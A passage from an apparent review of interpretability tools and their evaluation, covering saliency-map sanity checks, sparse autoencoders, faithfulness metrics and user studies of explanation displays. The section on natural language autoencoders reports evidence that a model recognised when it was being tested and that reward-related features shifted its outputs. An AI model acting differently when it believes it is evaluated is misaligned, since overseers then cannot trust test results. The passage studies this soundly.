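Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found the same effect with photographs. They randomised an image-recognition network step by step, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the maps after each step. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training. People expect the network to use the outline of the main object,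 which is probably why such maps convince them.

In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses produces the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Plain gradient maps passed both tests.

Later research has made the randomisation test less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the parts of each image that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's score for its answer fell. On this test, guided backpropagation beat three gradient-based methods that had done better under randomisation. One reason is that gradients in deep networks are noisy, and noisy maps pass the randomisation test easily because they do not resemble each other. Another is that randomising the upper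 layers of a network leaves the lower ones intact, so some parts of the image still do not affect its output and a faithful map should partly persist. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. If the radiologist's map is unchanged by randomisation, it provides no evidence of what the network learned from training, but this doesn't prove that the method always fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

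Researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to extract features from language models with random weights and had another model label them. In many settings, the labels predicted where the features were active about as well as labels for a trained model's features did. But the features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to single words.

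In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. A feature page that looks interpretable is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

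### Colours, maps and examples

Even a sound method can produce a misleading picture. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, gives each pixel a positive or negative score. Adebayo and colleagues found that when the colours showed only the size of the scores, a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. With the signs included, the correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. For example, if the scores of three pixels change from 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1 to −0.8, 0.6 and −0.1, a colour scale that ignores signs shows no difference. The bird persists because the method multiplies by the input, which carries the shapes in the photograph into the map.

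Projection to two dimensions can hide what matters altogether. In an invented example, a network that decides on loans has three activations:

- The first is −5 for paper forms and 5 for online forms.
- The second is −1 for short forms and 1 for long ones.
- The third is −0.5 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0.5 otherwise.

The score is twice the third activation, and the bank lends if the score is positive. All eight combinations of activations are equally common. The three activations have variances of 25, 1 and 0.25. A two-dimensional map made by principal component analysis therefore keeps the first two, which vary most, and drops the third.

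| Long form from | Activations | Position on the map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper applicant, missed a payment | (−5, 1, −0.5) | (−5, 1) | −1 |
| Paper applicant, never missed one | (−5, 1, 0.5) | (−5, 1) | 1 |
| Online applicant, missed a payment | (5, 1, −0.5) | (5, 1) | −1 |
| Online applicant, never missed one | (5, 1, 0.5) | (5, 1) | 1 |

The map shows two clear clusters, paper and online, but moving an applicant from one to the other does not change the score. Changing the third activation turns a refusal into an approval without moving the applicant's dot. The map preserves 26/26.25, or 99%, of the variance, so a high percentage does not show that a map is faithful to the model. The same caution applies to the principal component views in HeadVis.

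The choice of examples creates another gap. If a feature is active in 1,000 passages and its page shows the 20 strongest, all of them French contracts, the user has seen 2% of the cases. The rest might be any kind of formal writing, and a label based on those 20 passages would miss this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) adds that labels are usually tested by whether they predict where the feature is active, which cannot distinguish what the feature does from something that merely accompanies it. As the steering experiments showed, such a label may also fail to predict what changing the feature will do.

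### Predict, change, compare

A more demanding test has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to predict how a change to an input or an internal state will affect the output.
2. Make that change in the original model.
3. Compare the result with the prediction.

Swapping Texas features for California ones, as in the attribution graph for the Dallas question, is a test of this kind. Šekrst and Geld consider this the best available standard, though imperfect. Although the features come from a substitute for the original network, the original produces the answer, so predictions based on a wrong graph will tend to fail.

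If the output is a number, one way to score the match over several changes is

agreement = 1 − Σ(actual change − predicted change)² / Σ(actual change)²

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the explanation did no better than always predicting no change. Suppose the refused applicant receives a simple linear explanation, like those LIME produces, in which each extra year in the job adds 0.4 points and each percentage point of debt subtracts 0.1.

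| Change | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| One year in the job becomes three | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Debts fall from 40% to 35% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| One year in the job becomes eight | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Debts fall from 40% to 20% | +2.0 | +1.0 |

Agreement is 1 for the two small changes but 0.45 for all four, because the explanation leaves out the points where the curves go flat, at five years and at 30%. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the range of changes tested. The changes also need to be realistic. Blurring part of a photograph, for instance, creates an image unlike those the network learned from.

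When the explanation is in words, someone has to turn it into a prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave this job to five language models. Each saw another model's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a similar question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its first answer. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

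If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement.

The team tested 18 models, all from before the current generation, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the team swapped the sexes.

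A positive gain shows that an explanation carries useful information, but not that it describes the cause of the model's decisions. An explanation that mentions an applicant's postcode might predict those decisions well even if the model uses income, which varies with postcode. All such tests are indirect and can disagree, as the blurring and randomisation tests did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) regards measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

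### ELIA and its claim checker

Some tools now add a written explanation to their charts, which is one more thing that can be unfaithful. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a web application that explains a language model, OLMo-2, to people who are not specialists. It offers three analyses:

- *Attribution analysis* draws a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer, using one of three methods. It also finds similar documents in the training data.
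- *Function vector analysis* compares the prompt's activations with average activations for 120 kinds of task, such as translating into German or naming capitals, and plots them in three dimensions.
- *Circuit tracing* draws a graph of the features that are active in each layer and how they influence one another.

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives each chart with a summary of its data, writes an explanation, and then lists the factual claims in it. Software compares numerical claims with the data and prompts Qwen again to assess whether more general claims are plausible.

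| Analysis | Claims verified | Range across types of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 181 of 204 | 86.8–91.8% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 91.7–100% |
| Circuits | 297 of 308 | 96.0–97.8% |

These figures measure whether the text matches the chart's data, not whether the chart matches OLMo-2. Published examples also show that the checker can be lenient. It verified a claim that the word "of" had ensured the correct answer, "Paris", because the word's average attribution was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. An attribution above the threshold does not show that the word ensured the answer. Qwen also accepted a claim that high activations suggested strong confidence in the output, based on the general principle that late layers bring information together.

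Using one model as both writer and checker makes such errors more likely to survive, because a mistaken idea about layers can affect both roles. Eidt and Feldhus recognise this risk and limit it with fixed settings, hard-coded rules and direct comparisons with the data. Fixed settings make the verdicts repeatable but not independent of the writer. A better safeguard would be to use a different model as the checker and include some deliberately false claims to see how many it catches.

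In an intervention test, the team also found that removing the features and paths identified by circuit tracing changed the probability of OLMo-2's output far more than removing random ones. This is evidence that the circuits are faithful to the model, but not that the sentences describing them are accurate.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each analysis. On average, novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding across experience levels.

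The results do not establish this. With nine questions, a score of 0.95 means novices missed less than half a question on average, so experts had almost no room to do better. Harder questions might have revealed a large gap. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the study could easily have missed a strong relationship. Since nobody answered the questions without the written explanations, the high scores may reflect easy questions or help from the facilitator, whom users often relied on.

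Participants especially liked the three-dimensional plot and gave its clarity a median rating of 5 out of 5. The plot uses principal component analysis, so it could be just as clear if its clusters were unrelated to the model's output.

### ExCritique

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, developed a tool that lets people check AI-written explanations and the automatic scores for them. In their study, a model answers multiple-choice questions about images, then writes an explanation for the answer it has already chosen. Each explanation gets three scores from 0 to 1:

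- *Visual fidelity* is the share of its claims about the image that another model confirms.
- *Contrastiveness* measures how strongly it supports the chosen answer over the alternatives, after software has masked the answers in the text.
- *Concept attribution* is the share of relevant things in the image that it mentions.

None of these scores measures faithfulness, because they compare the text with the image or the answer, not with the model's calculation. They can also miss plain errors. In one case, the model wrongly classified two solutions as equally concentrated, yet its explanation scored 0.75 for visual fidelity and a perfect 1.00 for contrastiveness. In another, the model wrongly labelled the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, yet its explanation received the full score for concept attribution because it mentioned both animals.

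ExCritique makes such cases easier to find. Users can select a range on each score's histogram, see the matching cases on a map and open the evidence behind a score. A separate language model places the images on the map according to what they contain, so the clusters do not show how the model under study represents the images.

Sixteen people with machine learning experience, most of them PhD students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface. They reported an average of 2.44 possible problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). Nobody verified the problems independently, so ExCritique may have led participants to report more real problems, more false alarms or both. Some criticisms were clearly sound. For example, several participants noticed that masking the answers could leave contrastiveness with almost nothing to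 measure, as when an explanation depends on whether a shirt is black or white.

### Natural language autoencoders

Instead of describing a chart, a natural language autoencoder describes activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model together. The first turns the activations at one token into a few short passages of English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Their reconstruction score is

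1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The versions for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the text's meaning rather than in a hidden code.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

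Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it correctly describes what they do. One of the team's own results supports this argument. When a text was about Korean historical records, the description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. False claims related to the real subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, so training can reward false claims that are close to the subject.

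Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the team edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description made the model more likely to give odd numbers instead of even ones, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link to the model's choice, but not that the activations contain a belief about rewards. The result was also fragile, and the effect of the reward instruction could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

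The claims that matter most for safety are the hardest to check. For 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but under 1% of ordinary conversations, descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being tested. The figure moved in the expected direction when researchers made tests more realistic or steered the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that it would also move this way if the activations only tracked the artificial style of the prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the figure only for comparisons, not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

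The team treats the descriptions as leads to follow up with other methods. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the answer began. The team suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

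## What the tools do to users' understanding, trust and decisions

An explanation can match the model exactly and still be no help to the person reading it. Researchers therefore test users as well as explanations, but "understanding" and "trust" mean different things in different studies. It helps to separate four outcomes:

- *Feeling informed* is a user's own sense of understanding the model, which researchers measure with rating scales.
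- *Predicting the model* means correctly anticipating its output for a new case, or its behaviour in a conversation.
- *Calibrated trust* means being as confident in the model as its record justifies, and so relying on it where it tends to be right and doubting it where it tends to be wrong.
- *Deciding better* means making more accurate decisions with the tool than without it.

Each of these can occur without the other three, as four imaginary loan officers show.

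| The only outcome achieved | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Feeling informed | An officer finds the model's curves clear but misreads their scale, predicts most scores wrongly and approves whatever the model approves |
| Predicting the model | An officer can work out any score with a pencil but has no idea why the penalties exist or how often the model is right, and follows it every time |
| Calibrated trust | An officer has never seen the curves but knows from past loans that the model is unreliable when a score is near zero. The officer doubts those cases but has no better way to decide them |
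| Deciding better | The bank orders an officer to follow the model. Fewer loans go bad, though the officer neither understands nor trusts it |

Much of the evidence in earlier sections, such as users' opinions of GAM Changer and VIME, concerns only the first outcome. ELIA's quiz tested knowledge, but it was too easy to reveal much.

### A chatbot's traits on display

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) of the MIT Media Lab tested whether showing people a chatbot's internal state helps them judge its behaviour. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The display covered six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sophistication and roboticness. Each trait has an opposite, such as honesty for sycophancy.

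The software computes a trait's score as follows:

1. Another language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a chatbot. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. Llama answers 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 400 answers. A third model discards those that do not show the intended trait.
3. The average activations for the trait, minus the average for its opposite, give the trait's direction, *v*.
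4. During a conversation, the software takes the activations *a* at the end of the user's message, just before the reply begins, and computes

s = (a · v) / |v|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, if *v* is (1, 2), then |v|² is 5. Activations of (3, 1) score (3 + 2)/5 = 1, so they extend as far in the trait's direction as *v* itself. Activations of (2, −1) score (2 − 2)/5 = 0. The software then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, because raw scores for different traits are not comparable.

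To validate the scores, the team had Claude write 100 system prompts per trait, at ten requested levels. The requested level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for every trait (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people rated 60 of these prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point out of ten on average.

This is good evidence that the scores reflect the instructions a model receives, but weaker evidence that they reflect its replies. In simulated conversations with one of the chatbots, messages written to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages written to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make the model much more sycophantic, or the score did not detect the change.

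For the trial, 246 people in the United States each had two ten-minute chats, one with an obedient assistant and one with a bold character willing to play any role. Each time, they read the system prompt, rated the traits they expected, chatted about whatever they liked and rated the traits again. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. In the second, the team randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

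- *No display* (81 people): a list of the traits with definitions.
- *Static display* (85 people): a ring-shaped chart with a wedge for each trait and each opposite, computed from the system prompt alone and never updated.
- *Multi-turn display* (80 people): the same chart updated after every message, a panel tracing one trait through the conversation, and pulsing cues that marked the largest change.

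The main measure compares a person's ratings after the chat, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the average scores over the conversation:

error = √(Σ(rating − score)² / 6)

An error of 0.5 could mean missing every trait by 0.5, or getting five exactly right and missing the sixth by about 1.2. Karny and colleagues call this "calibration error", but it doesn't include how confident people were, so it is closer to a measure of how well they predicted the model than of how well calibrated their trust was.

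Errors in the first chat were about 0.6 to 0.7, and talking to the chatbot made people's ratings slightly less accurate than their initial guesses. In the second chat, people with either display had lower errors than people without one (d = −0.36), and errors were lower with the multi-turn display than with the static one (d = −0.32). Here *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and a negative value means a lower error. Both effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display has a lower error than a random person without one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit came mostly with the role-playing character, whose scores moved more from message to message.

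The multi-turn display's advantage is the less secure of the two results (p = 0.037). It appeared when Karny and colleagues compared ratings with the average score, but not with the score at the start or end of the conversation. They argue that the average best fits the task, but their instructions did not specify which part of the conversation to rate, and they did not register their hypotheses in advance.

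The displays may also have curbed overconfidence. Over the study, people without a display raised their ratings of their own ability to predict the chatbot by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27, although their accuracy had not improved. People with a display showed no significant increase. This is only suggestive, because a significant rise in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differed.

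A bigger problem is that the scores shown on the display were also used as the right answers. People who saw the scores gave ratings closer to them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they could not just copy one reading. However, a participant could have based a rating on roughly where a wedge had been for most of the chat, without learning anything else about the chatbot.

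Two participants' experiences illustrate the problem. One, who had the static display, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" while the chart still showed mild empathy. The hidden empathy score had turned sharply negative after a question about retirement savings, which matched this participant's impression. The other had the multi-turn display but ignored it, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy based on its replies. The empathy score averaged −0.38, so this rating counted as a large error in the trial, even though the replies did read as supportive. The activations may have reflected a coldness that was not apparent in the text, or the score may have been wrong. Having people rate the transcripts without seeing the scores would help to settle this.

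The results also come from one small model and two short conversations. The trait directions apply only to that model, and a companion chatbot's behaviour may change over weeks rather than minutes.

### Trust without different choices

The same team's earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), had less encouraging results. In it, 80 people wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that offers emotional support, predicted the chatbot's traits and chatted with it for ten minutes. They could revise the prompt at any time. Forty-two of them saw a ring-shaped chart of the traits that the software predicted from the prompt.

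Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse, counting opposites separately. They expected more empathy, honesty and humour than the scores showed, and less sycophancy and seriousness. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. The scores were also less reliable than in the later trial. The requested level of a trait explained less than 60% of the variation in scores for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination.

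People with the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. After the chat, they trusted their chatbot more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13, d = 0.46). This effect is doubtful, because they started out slightly more trusting and the change in trust over the session did not differ between the groups. Both groups wrote about the same number of prompt versions (1.64 on average with the chart, 1.58 without), and their finished chatbots had similar traits.

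The study could not show whether the chart improved participants' predictions, because they made their predictions before seeing it and afterwards only rated how well they thought they could predict the chatbot. One participant's comment suggests that the chart could have been useful. The participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then received false information.

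### Confident misreading

Professionals can also feel informed when they are wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists a model that predicts incomes from census records. Six used the shape functions of a GAM in InterpretML, and five used charts of SHAP values for another model of similar accuracy. The team had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, it had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age.

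On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. This is a generous count, because the questions pointed them to the relevant variables and any expression of doubt counted as noticing. Four people questioned the spike at 38, but one participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Yet the group rated its confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

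The team then surveyed 197 practitioners. Those who saw GAM charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than those who saw SHAP charts, and with less mental effort. About half of each group saw scrambled charts, which presented the least important variables as the most important. Scrambling lowered people's confidence in the model but not in the explanations. It made no significant difference to whether they thought the model was ready for use, and overall only 18.3% gave it a low readiness rating.

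A GAM's curves show exactly how the model makes its predictions, so these mistakes came from the readers and the design of the charts. Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, co-wrote the paper, so the researchers were not testing a rival's tool. The participants were unfamiliar with the dataset, though, and might have been more suspicious of their own data.

### Predicting a model but missing its mistakes

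*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model simple enough for anyone to follow reduces misreading. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight input variables, and its weights were either visible or hidden, depending on the group. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

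People who saw the weights of the two-variable model predicted its output best. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-variable model with hidden weights, although following it would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate.

Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

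The other two experiments suggest that the disadvantage arose because the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this distraction information overload, which fits the results, though they did not measure attention directly.

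Visible weights seem more useful for checking a model before use than for supervising its individual predictions. In the pneumonia project, a visible term exposed a dangerous error to researchers who were examining the model, whereas participants in the apartment study were judging one apartment at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used the visible weight for bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would get wrong.

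### Explanations and joint decisions

Many researchers had reported that explanations help people make better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and letting it decide alone would have worked best. In one study, people identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

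Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

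However, on the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations of the AI's answers tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of 10.5 percentage points on the other 8 would cancel a gain of 2 points on the 42. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when misplaced trust increases greatly.

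The team also tried an adaptive explanation, which added the case for another answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate overall, since people who doubt the AI's answer may still not know the correct one.

Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect these results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

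### Permission to adjust

People can also make better decisions without knowing how a model works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how well students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They knew which variables the model used and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but not how it reached its forecasts.

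In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second, with 816 people, 47% chose the model without adjustment and 68–71% chose it with adjustment, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People who were allowed to adjust also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model. In a third study, adjusting forecasts made people more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

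A small amount of control can make people more willing to accept a model, whether or not their changes improve it. This was useful in Dietvorst and colleagues' study because the model forecast better than most participants. But a doctor who has corrected one curve in a pneumonia model might become less alert to errors in the others. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, call a similar risk "customisation bias", in which users trust a system too much because they mistake its output for a reflection of their own input. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test editing tools, and their participants changed single forecasts rather than a model's parameters.

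### Interactivity or more information

Tools that let users act on a model usually also show them more information, so any benefit could come from the control or the information. The multi-turn display in the MIT trial gave newer information than the static one, let users click back through the conversation and drew their attention to changes. Karny and colleagues tested these features together, so their result cannot show which of them helped.

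Researchers could test whether interacting with a model helps users beyond the information it gives them. One group of loan officers would change an applicant's years in the job and watch the score, while another group would get a printed table of the same scores. If both groups then predicted new scores equally well, the information would explain the benefit. If the first group did better, the interaction would have helped too.

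The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of control, because everyone had the same model and the same description of it. But they measured acceptance and accuracy, not understanding. In the test of CoExplain, the rule-editing system, people who could edit the model understood it better than people who could only read explanations. Editing also gives people extra information, though, because it shows them the effect of each change. Karny and colleagues cite a study in which users felt more in control, and were more aware of the assumptions in a language model's reasoning, when they could edit the reasoning as an interactive structure instead of reading it as plain text. A sense of control is closer to feeling informed than to being able to predict what the model will do.

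### Agreement and conflict between studies

The studies agree most clearly that users' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to its other effects. Users gave good ratings to the chart in *Neural Transparency*, the visualisations that Kaur and colleagues tested and the explanations of beer reviews, but the expected improvements in behaviour or accuracy were small or absent. Trust alone is no better a measure of success. According to research that Karny and colleagues review, even unfaithful explanations can increase trust, and people who read a model's reasoning base their trust mainly on whether they agree with its answer.

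The findings on trust conflict. In *Neural Transparency*, people with a display trusted the chatbot more than people without one, but in the later trial trust rose in the group without a display. This may be because people in the first study were judging a chatbot they had designed themselves, while those in the second were watching for changes in someone else's.

Ziadeh and Knoche found similar conflicts when they reviewed 37 user studies of AI that helps people analyse data. Some studies found that users followed the AI's advice too readily, and others found little sign of this. Counterfactuals increased trust in some systems but only added mental effort in another. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that differences in tasks and expertise explain much of the disagreement. An experienced doctor, for instance, can often judge a recommendation from the patient's data and so needs an explanation less.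 Inconsistent definitions make this hard to test. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that most studies of explainable AI measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure them.

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues support the idea that the task matters. Explaining the AI's answer made people worse at catching its mistakes on beer reviews but better at catching them on book reviews, where accuracy rose by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those book reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see, and participants may have learned from them to be careful.

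## How these tools have been evaluated so far

Researchers test these tools in such different ways that conflicting results are hard to reconcile. A paper that introduces a tool usually includes some mix of a worked scenario, expert interviews, a questionnaire and a small task study. Randomised trials are rarer, and most test displays or advice rather than editing.

### Common kinds of evidence

In a usage scenario, the designers walk through a problem that their tool can solve. For example, the trainee doctor who used LLM Analyzer was imaginary, and the first account of GAM Changer presented its pneumonia edits as hypothetical. A scenario shows that a finding is possible with the tool. But the designers chose the problem and knew how the tool worked, so a scenario can't show how often other people would make the same finding or a false one.

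Interviews are good at exposing confusion that designers did not expect, such as the belief that the SemanticLens slider changed the model's weights. Interviews with eight participants can show that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. Usability questionnaires are useful before a larger study because they record whether people found a tool clear and pleasant, but they do not test whether anyone understood the model.

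Task studies measure what people do, and a randomised trial can also show whether the tool caused a difference between groups. But trial participants are often members of the public doing a short task, and when a tool combines several changes, the trial measures only their combined effect.

No review seems to count the evaluation methods used for interactive model editors specifically. The closest is the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, who searched five databases in May 2024. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached their last round of checks, 84 contained no user study. Of the 82 they kept, 41 used only quantitative methods such as rating scales, 10 used only qualitative methods such as interviews, and 31 used both. The review does not give the number of randomised trials.

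Of the 41 quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. An experiment that splits 16 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.5 times the typical spread among individuals. The chatbot displays in the previous section had an effect of 0.36 on that scale, which would take about 120 people per group to detect as reliably. Having everyone try both versions reduces the number needed, but rarely enough to make 16 participants enough. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians to interview them thoroughly instead.

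### Frameworks for choosing a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation has experts do their real task, or a shortened version of it. Loan officers might decide applications with and without the model's curves while researchers count the mistakes.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task, and they need not be experts. They might predict the model's output from an explanation, or say which input would have to change to reverse a decision.
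- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal measure, such as the number of terms in a model, serves as a proxy for interpretability.

Proxy measures take little effort to use, but researchers first have to show that they track what people can do. In the apartment-price experiments, having few, visible weights was a good proxy for how well people could predict the model's output, but a poor one for how well they used its advice. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed recording how well each explanation method works on each real task, then looking for patterns that would predict which methods suit a new task. They expected this to be expensive, since every combination of method and task needs its own study.

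Researchers can also easily claim a level that their study doesn't fully meet. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe their expert evaluation of XALIGN as closest to the application-grounded level, because three domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset. The paper's other evidence is two case studies by the tool's designers. Doshi-Velez and Kim set a stricter standard, which is whether an explanation improves the result of the task, for example by helping people find more errors.

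*A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) starts from the design of the display. Its model has four levels, and a design can go wrong in a different way at each. The last column of the table applies these levels to GAM Changer.

| Level | What can go wrong | Suitable tests | Question for GAM Changer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The intended users do not have this problem | Observe and interview them; later, see whether they adopt the tool | Do physicians need to change risk curves? |
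| Abstraction | The tool shows the wrong thing | Have the intended users do their own work with it | Is redrawing one curve at a time the right operation? |
| Encoding and interaction | The display does not get its content across | Measure time and errors in a laboratory study | Can users see which patients an edit affects? |
| Algorithm | The software is too slow | Measure its time and memory use | Do the accuracy figures update quickly enough? |

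A mistake at one level carries down to the levels below it, so even a well-drawn chart is useless if it shows the wrong thing. Bad results are also hard to interpret, because a clumsy display can make a sound idea look worthless.

Munzner mainly warns against testing a tool at the wrong level. A laboratory study in which the designers set the tasks cannot show that users have the problem the tool is meant to solve. The study of GAM Changer with data scientists had this limitation. Munzner recommends informal usability studies as preparation but does not count them as validation. She calls field studies of deployed tools "far too rare". None of the user studies described in earlier sections followed people through weeks of ordinary work with a tool.

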